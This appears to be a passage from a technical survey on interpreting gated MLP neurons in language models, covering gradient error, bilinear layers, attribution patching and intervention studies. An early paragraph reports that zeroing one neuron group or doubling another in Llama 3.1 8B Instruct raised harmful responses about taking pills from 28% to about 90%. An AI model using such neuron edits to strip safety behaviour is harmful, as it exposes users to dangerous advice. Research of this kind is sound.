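ADAG gives the input attributions to a language model, which writes a description. A second model predicts the attributions from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. On eight groups of neurons from the Texas circuit, the automatic descriptions scored 0.77 on average and a human expert's scored 0.78. For effects on the output, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65.

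A high score means that the description fits the attributions, but the attributions may still be wrong. One reason for caution is that, in later layers, most of a neuron's input attribution goes to the special token that marks the beginning of a text. This is probably because attention heads tend to focus on that token when no other token is more relevant. ADAG leaves the token out, so in those layers its descriptions cover less than half of the total that RelP's conservation rule accounts for. The remaining attributions may still be the informative ones, but they don't add up to the whole activation.

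Interventions again provide better support. ADAG analysed more than 150 variants of a prompt that can lead Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about taking pills. On the basic prompt, 28% of responses were harmful. Input attribution linked one group of 13 neurons to the word "pills", and the group's description suggested that it steers the model towards safer answers. Setting these neurons to zero raised the harmful response rate to 88%, although about a fifth of the responses became incoherent. Doubling the activations of another group, which the analysis linked to the word "ridiculous", raised the rate to 90%.

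## How well does the gradient predict what happens when the input really changes?

The gradient is the rate at which a neuron's activation changes with its input, measured at a single point. Ablation, patching and steering move the input a finite distance, and the rate can change along the way. A gated neuron's formula is simple enough that we can calculate the resulting error in the gradient's prediction exactly, but we need experiments to find out how much that error matters in trained models.

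### The second-order term

Let the input move a distance t along a unit direction d. The gate reading changes by t(g·d) and the up reading by t(u·d), so the new activation is

a(x + td) = φ(g·x + t g·d)(u·x + t u·d)

Expanding this in powers of t gives the old activation, then t times the directional sensitivity, and then

½t²[φ''(g·x)(u·x)(g·d)² + 2φ'(g·x)(g·d)(u·d)]

where φ'' is the rate at which the slope φ' changes. The φ'' part comes from the bend in the activation function. The other part comes from the multiplication. If both weight vectors read d, the step changes both factors of the product, which adds a term proportional to the square of the step. This happens even where φ is a straight line.

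For the example neuron and a direction d with g·d = u·d = 0.5, SiLU's curvature adds only 0.038 to the bracket, while the multiplication adds 0.545. The curvature adds little because SiLU is almost straight at a gate reading of 2, where φ'' = 0.050.

| Step along d | New readings | True change | Gradient alone | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5, 3.5 | 2.801 | 2.517 | 2.808 |
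| −1 | 1.5, 2.5 | −2.219 | −2.517 | −2.226 |
| −4 | 0, 1 | −5.285 | −10.068 | −5.404 |
| −8 | −2, −1 | −5.046 | −20.136 | −1.482 |

A step of −4 brings the gate reading to zero and removes the activation of 5.285. The gradient predicts a fall of 10.07, nearly twice as much. The second-order term corrects most of this error, but at a step of −8 the gate has closed and neither estimate is accurate.

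The error depends on how much a step along d changes the gate reading and the up reading. If it changes only the up reading, the activation is a linear function of t and the gradient is exact for a step of any length. If it changes only the gate reading, the error comes entirely from the curvature of φ. A step of 1 along g raises the example activation by 3.288, very close to the predicted 3.272. The error is larger near a gate reading of 0, where φ'' reaches its maximum of 0.5. Starting from a gate reading of 0 and an up reading of 3, the same step adds 2.193, while the gradient predicts 1.5.

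With a ReLU gate, the second-order estimate is exact until the gate's pre-activation crosses zero, because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) describes gated layers in general as piecewise quadratic, whereas ordinary MLPs are piecewise linear.

Often no approximation is needed, because if the step in x is known, the formula for a(x + td) gives the exact new activation from the two readings and two dot products. Approximations, such as the first-order steering formula of Adila and colleagues, are useful for comparing many possible steps at once or for estimating effects that pass through other layers. If the step is in the residual stream, the normalisation adds its own curvature, because r also changes.

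### The blind spot

When both readings are zero, both route weights are zero, so the gradient is zero too. Judged by the gradient, every upstream direction looks unconnected to the neuron, but a step along any direction that has a nonzero dot product with both weight vectors will activate it. With g·d = u·d = 0.5, a step of 4 makes both readings 2 and the activation 3.523. A step of −4 makes both readings −2 and the activation 0.477. The second-order estimate is 2 in both cases, which is exactly the average of the two activations.

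The gradient could easily mislead someone who computes it on texts that lack a neuron's concept. If both of the neuron's readings are near zero on those texts, the neuron ranks last by gradient, even though patching in the concept can still make it fire. Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the slope over a path instead of using only the slope at the start.

For standard normal inputs and perpendicular unit weights, both readings lie within 0.25 of zero about 4% of the time. When they do, the neuron's sensitivity is at most 0.21, roughly a quarter of its root-mean-square value.

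The derivative along a direction can be zero even at an input where the gradient is large. At readings of 2 and −3, the effects through the two routes cancel for the direction used earlier, with g·d = 0.474 and u·d = 0.880. But a step of 1 along that direction raises the activation from −5.285 to −4.837, and a step of −1 raises it to −4.864, because the activation is at a minimum along that line. Testing a step each way therefore reveals a response that the derivative doesn't show.

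### Bilinear MLPs, where second order is exact

Without φ, a gated neuron's activation is (g·x)(u·x), a sum of products of pairs of input entries. The second-order expansion then has no error. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, uses this to describe a layer without choosing an input. For a direction o in the layer's output, the interaction matrix (the same kind of matrix as Sₖ in the account of massive activations) is

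Q = ½ Σᵢ (wᵢ·o)(gᵢuᵢᵀ + uᵢgᵢᵀ)

where i runs over the neurons. Entry jk of Q gives the strength with which input entries j and k act together. The layer's output along o is x·Qx, and a step td changes it by exactly

2t(d·Qx) + t²(d·Qd)

The gradient supplies the t term and the curvature the t² term. Both come from the matrix Q, so anyone who has it doesn't need to compute a new gradient at every input. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that this description is exact because the architecture imposes it.

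Because Q is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors vₖ with real eigenvalues λₖ, and

x·Qx = Σₖ λₖ(vₖ·x)²

Each eigenvector contributes separately to the activation. A bilinear version of the example neuron has the eigenvectors (g + u)/√2 and (g − u)/√2, with eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5. When the readings are 2 and 3, the eigenvectors contribute 6.25 and −0.25, which add up to the activation of 6.

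Pearce and colleagues used this method to find a negation circuit in a six-layer bilinear model trained on simple stories. One sparse autoencoder feature in an MLP's output is active on words like "not" and promotes positive words like "good". In its interaction matrix, input features for negation and negative sentiment interact strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves. The output feature therefore activates only when both are present, like a logical AND. When neither is present, the gradient for each is almost zero, but the matrix shows their interaction directly.

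That matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding negation strongly activates the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. An estimate from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's activation, or 0.76 on only the inputs where that feature was active.

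Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also looked at output features more broadly in three bilinear language models. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough to give a correlation above 0.75, again counting only inputs on which the feature was active. But the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training one for 16 times as long raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, but lowered its normalised reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. A low correlation may therefore reflect a poorly trained autoencoder rather than a complicated layer.

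They also built masks from a bilinear image classifier's eigenvectors, without running the model, and added them to images of handwritten digits. The masks reduced the classifier's accuracy more than randomly permuted versions of them did.

### How much carries over to SwiGLU?

SiLU and GELU both satisfy φ(z) − φ(−z) = z. Reversing the input flips the sign of both readings, so

a(x) + a(−x) = (g·x)(u·x)

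The example neuron's activation is 5.285 when its readings are 2 and 3, and 0.715 when they are −2 and −3. The two activations sum to 6, the bilinear activation. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) describes a method for recovering a gated block. The method uses activation-specific identities to separate the block's responses at x and −x. It also uses the block's second derivatives, which depend on φ' and φ'' as in the formula above.

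guydar, in *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, a blog post, uses the same property to relate the two kinds of layer. If a direction produces a strong response in a bilinear layer, then either that direction or its reverse produces at least half the response in the SwiGLU layer with the same weights. The post proves this for inputs of unlimited length and lists that as a drawback, since real inputs have limited length. But the two SwiGLU responses add up to the bilinear response at any length, so one of them must always be at least half as large.

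This guarantee is useful but weak. We can't tell from it whether x or −x produces the strong response, and the one that does may never occur on real text. As guydar notes, a SwiGLU layer may also respond more strongly to directions that the bilinear analysis misses.

Another option is to fit a quadratic function to the gated layer. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the best fit on average over Gaussian inputs. For a SiLU neuron with perpendicular unit weights and standard normal inputs, it is

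(0.207 + 0.5 g·x)(u·x)

The quadratic fit accounts for 82% of the variance in the activation, compared with 12% for the best linear function. It can still be far off at a particular input. At readings of 2 and 3, for example, it gives 3.62, while the actual activation is 5.285. Belrose and Rigg derived the method for gated layers but tested it on an ordinary ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, where the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs.

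We can also change the model so that its gate is linear. Pearce and colleagues did this by fine-tuning TinyLlama while gradually reducing β in z·σ(βz) from 1 to 0. After 400 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. The interaction matrices describe the new model exactly, but they are not a reliable guide to the original because fine-tuning may have changed what the neurons do.

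In small models trained from scratch, SwiGLU needed 6% less training data to reach the bilinear model's final loss, but the two were practically equal after the same training time. Bilinear layers are therefore realistic for a new model built to be interpretable. For an existing SwiGLU model, the exact formula for each neuron is usually the better tool.

### Errors from the rest of the network

The second-order term above corrects a prediction of the neuron's own activation. Researchers often want to predict the model's output instead, and then most of the error can come from other layers. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, the error is

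½δ·Hδ + a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the step

Researchers can calculate the quadratic term, ½δ·Hδ, with one extra backward pass, where δ is the change in the input and H is the Hessian. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the gradient's estimate gives a reliability score, which also works for a single neuron. In the example, the score is 0.12 for a step of 1 and 0.46 for a step of −4, close to the true relative errors of 0.11 and 0.48.

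Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They tested attention heads in all models, individual neurons in GELU models and whole MLP outputs in Qwen. The naming task is the one in the first test of RelP, about who receives something:

| Model and task | Gradient alone | One second-order correction | Correction in five smaller steps |
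|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, naming | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, naming | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, naming | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction usually helps, but it made the Pythia estimates much worse because the steps were too large for a single quadratic. On factual prompts, even five steps left nearly all of the error. The reliability score is only a rough filter. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

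Zhang and Wang also tried correcting the error with a neuron's local curvature, ½f''(z)δ², where f is its activation function. This produced errors above 750%, worse than with no correction. The local curvature was almost uncorrelated with the whole network's curvature, which was 2 to 66 times larger. Their local estimate omits the product of the gate and up changes, which dominates in the example neuron, but including it still wouldn't capture the curvature of later layers. A researcher can therefore predict a neuron's new activation accurately and still be badly wrong about the effect on the model's answer.

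### Twelve neurons that compare numbers

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested individual gated neurons by intervention. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers, such as 99 and 61, then ran it on a corrupted prompt where the larger number was replaced with one smaller than the other, such as 12 and 61. Patching the right activations from the original prompt into the corrupted run makes the model answer 12, because the patch carries over which position holds the larger number but not the number itself.

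The input to the layer 14 MLP at the second number's position encodes the two numbers along nearly perpendicular directions. Replacing only the part of the activation in the plane of these directions switched the answer in 81% of cases when the first number had changed and in 95% when the second had.

To find the neurons involved, Hindupur and colleagues ranked all 37,888 neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 with a first-order estimate. They multiplied the change the patch caused in each neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer score with respect to that activation. Using 128 examples, they took the top 20 neurons for changes in the first number and the top 20 for changes in the second. Twelve neurons were on both lists, six in each layer.

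Hindupur and colleagues then patched the plane again on 400 other examples while freezing these 12 neurons at their values from the corrupted prompt. This significantly reduced the patch's success rate. For controls, they froze 12 random neurons instead. The gradient ranking therefore found a group of neurons that carries much of the patch's effect. The experiment doesn't check the score of any single neuron, and it uses the gradient of the output with respect to a neuron, not the neuron's gradient with respect to its inputs. Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the model needs these neurons, since it may have other ways to get the answer.

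Hindupur and colleagues recorded the activation of each of the 12 neurons for pairs of numbers from 11 to 99, in steps of 4. Some neurons in layer 14 respond only within a range of numbers, and others compare the two numbers only within a limited range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these signals and compare numbers over the whole range. Their activations are positive when the second number is larger and negative otherwise. The researchers attribute the local responses to SwiGLU's gate and its roughly quadratic behaviour where the neuron is active.

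These maps contain information that a gradient at one prompt can't provide. If a neuron responds most to numbers near 50, its derivative with respect to the number is zero where its activation peaks and has opposite signs on either side.

### Do the weights predict the causal edges?

Hindupur and colleagues also measured connections between the six neurons in layer 14 and the six in layer 15. They define the causal edge as the shift in the layer-15 neuron's activation when they set only the layer-14 neuron to its value from the original prompt. They divide this shift by the layer-15 neuron's standard deviation over 1,500 prompts, which removes the arbitrary scale of its up weights.

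The study shows virtual weights beside the causal edges. Here, a virtual weight is the cosine between the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's gate weights, with the normalisation's learned scales included. The study doesn't report a statistic for how well the virtual weights agree with the causal edges, so we can't tell from it whether the weights predict the edges.

The virtual weight and the causal edge are likely to disagree, because the virtual weight ignores the up weights, both readings, and the size of the earlier neuron's change. Suppose the earlier neuron's output weights have a dot product of 0.05 with the example neuron's gate weights and −0.15 with its up weights. Judging by the gate weights alone, raising the earlier activation should raise the later one. But if the earlier activation rises by 4, the example neuron's gate reading rises from 2 to 2.2, its up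 reading falls from 3 to 2.4, and its activation falls by 0.531. Dividing by a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a causal edge of −0.35. The full input gradient predicts −0.27, which has the right sign but is about a quarter too small.

A better comparison would therefore multiply the change in the earlier neuron's activation by the later neuron's sensitivity in the direction of the earlier neuron's output weights, then divide by the same standard deviation. This would give one prediction per pair of neurons, or 36 for each kind of prompt change. Even with a perfect formula for the MLP, the predictions would still differ somewhat from the measured changes, because the change in the earlier neuron can also reach the later one through the attention in layer 15.

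### Pushing whole MLP blocks along concept vectors

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured responses to finite steps in Qwen3-8B, but for whole MLP blocks rather than single neurons. Each of their concept vectors is a model's average activation on stories that express a concept, such as honesty, minus its average activation on matched stories that express the opposite.

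They took real inputs z to an MLP and moved them a distance k along a unit direction d, with k set to 10% of the median input length. The gain is

G(d) = average of [MLP(z + kd) − MLP(z)]·d / k

A gain of −0.2 means that the MLP writes a change a fifth the size of the push, in the opposite direction. The measurement covered about 1,000 directions per block, on 32 stories that Scherbakov and colleagues had held out. The directions included 64 concept vectors, random directions, directions for words that distinguish the stories, and the 512 principal axes of the input (the perpendicular directions along which it varies most).

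| Block | Concept vectors, median gain | Random directions, median gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| 10 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| 14 | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| 22 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| 26 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The middle blocks shrink concept vectors less than random directions, but this difference mostly reflects how much real inputs vary along each direction. Gain rises with that variance, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.88 in nearly all blocks from 6 to 30. In the middle blocks, a concept vector's gain differed by at most 0.004 from that of a principal axis with similar variance. The comparison with random directions is therefore little evidence that the MLPs treat concepts specially.

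The gain also gives little information about individual neurons. Each neuron contributes its change in activation multiplied by w·d, so a neuron that responds strongly to d but writes at right angles to it contributes nothing. The contributions of other neurons can cancel. The gain can therefore be near zero even when many neurons respond strongly to the concept.

Because the push goes in only one direction, the gain mixes the slope with some of the curvature. Pushing in both directions would separate them. In the example neuron, a step of 1 changes the activation at a rate of 2.801 and a step of −1 at a rate of 2.219. Their average is 2.510, close to the true slope of 2.517, and half their difference is 0.291, which matches the second-order term.

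### A protocol for testing the gradient

A convincing test would use the input gradient to predict how a gated neuron's activation will change, then change the input and compare the prediction with the actual change. None of these three intervention studies did this for individual neurons. The choice of steps, scores and controls can easily determine the result.

The steps should match the variation in real text. For each direction, a researcher can measure the input's standard deviation along it and take steps of about half, one and two standard deviations, forwards and backwards. The smallest steps mainly check the code, while the larger ones show where the gradient stops predicting the neuron's response accurately. Steering often goes well beyond this range. Scherbakov and colleagues steered with vectors 10 to 50% as long as a typical residual stream vector. In a model of width 4,096 with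 learned scales of 1, a 50% shift is about 32 units before renormalisation. If the direction has a cosine of −0.1 with the example neuron's gate weights, that shift is enough to close the neuron's gate.

The correlation between predicted and measured changes, and the share with the same sign, should be calculated separately for each neuron. Pooling all neurons can produce a high correlation just because some have much larger activations than others, and rescaling the up weights can create such differences without changing the model's output. The slope of measured against predicted changes should also be reported, because correlation misses errors of scale. If every prediction were twice the true change, the correlation would still be 1. Sign agreement needs a baseline, because if 90% of the changes are positive, always guessing "positive" is right 90% of the time.

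Control directions should have the same variance as the directions under test, as the gain measurements show. Control neurons should have similar activation sizes and a similar share of open gates. Hindupur and colleagues chose their frozen controls at random. But when they compared output weights with a direction, they used all 18,944 neurons in the layer as the baseline, because output weights favour some directions.

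If any choice depends on data, the test needs inputs that weren't used to make that choice. When Hindupur and colleagues fitted a direction to 16 examples, patching along it worked on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, so they used 128 instead. Testing can start with new prompts from the same template, though ordinary text is a harder test.

Finally, the changed inputs should resemble ones the model receives. This means changing the residual stream and normalising again, because moving x directly can give it a length that normalisation would never produce. Even real values can form an unnatural combination when patched in. When Hindupur and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream at the second number, the model got the first digit of the expected answer right in 98% of cases but the whole number in only 11.5%. It often mixed the two prompts, for example answering 30 when the original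 number was 70 and its replacement was 33. Patching only the two-dimensional plane gave the correct whole number in 94% of cases.

| Check | Hindupur and colleagues | Scherbakov and colleagues | Zhang and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural step sizes | Yes, values from real prompts | No, one step size for all directions in a block | Yes, differences between prompts |
| Correlation and sign agreement | Neither, for edges | Neither, measured changes only | Rank correlations for attention heads |
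| Matched random directions | Random neurons, not matched | Random directions, plus axes of similar variance | No |
| Unseen inputs | 400 examples of the same task | 32 held-out stories | Several tasks, with nothing to fit |
| Inputs that stay in distribution | Partly | No check reported | Mostly for swapped names, less so for random words |
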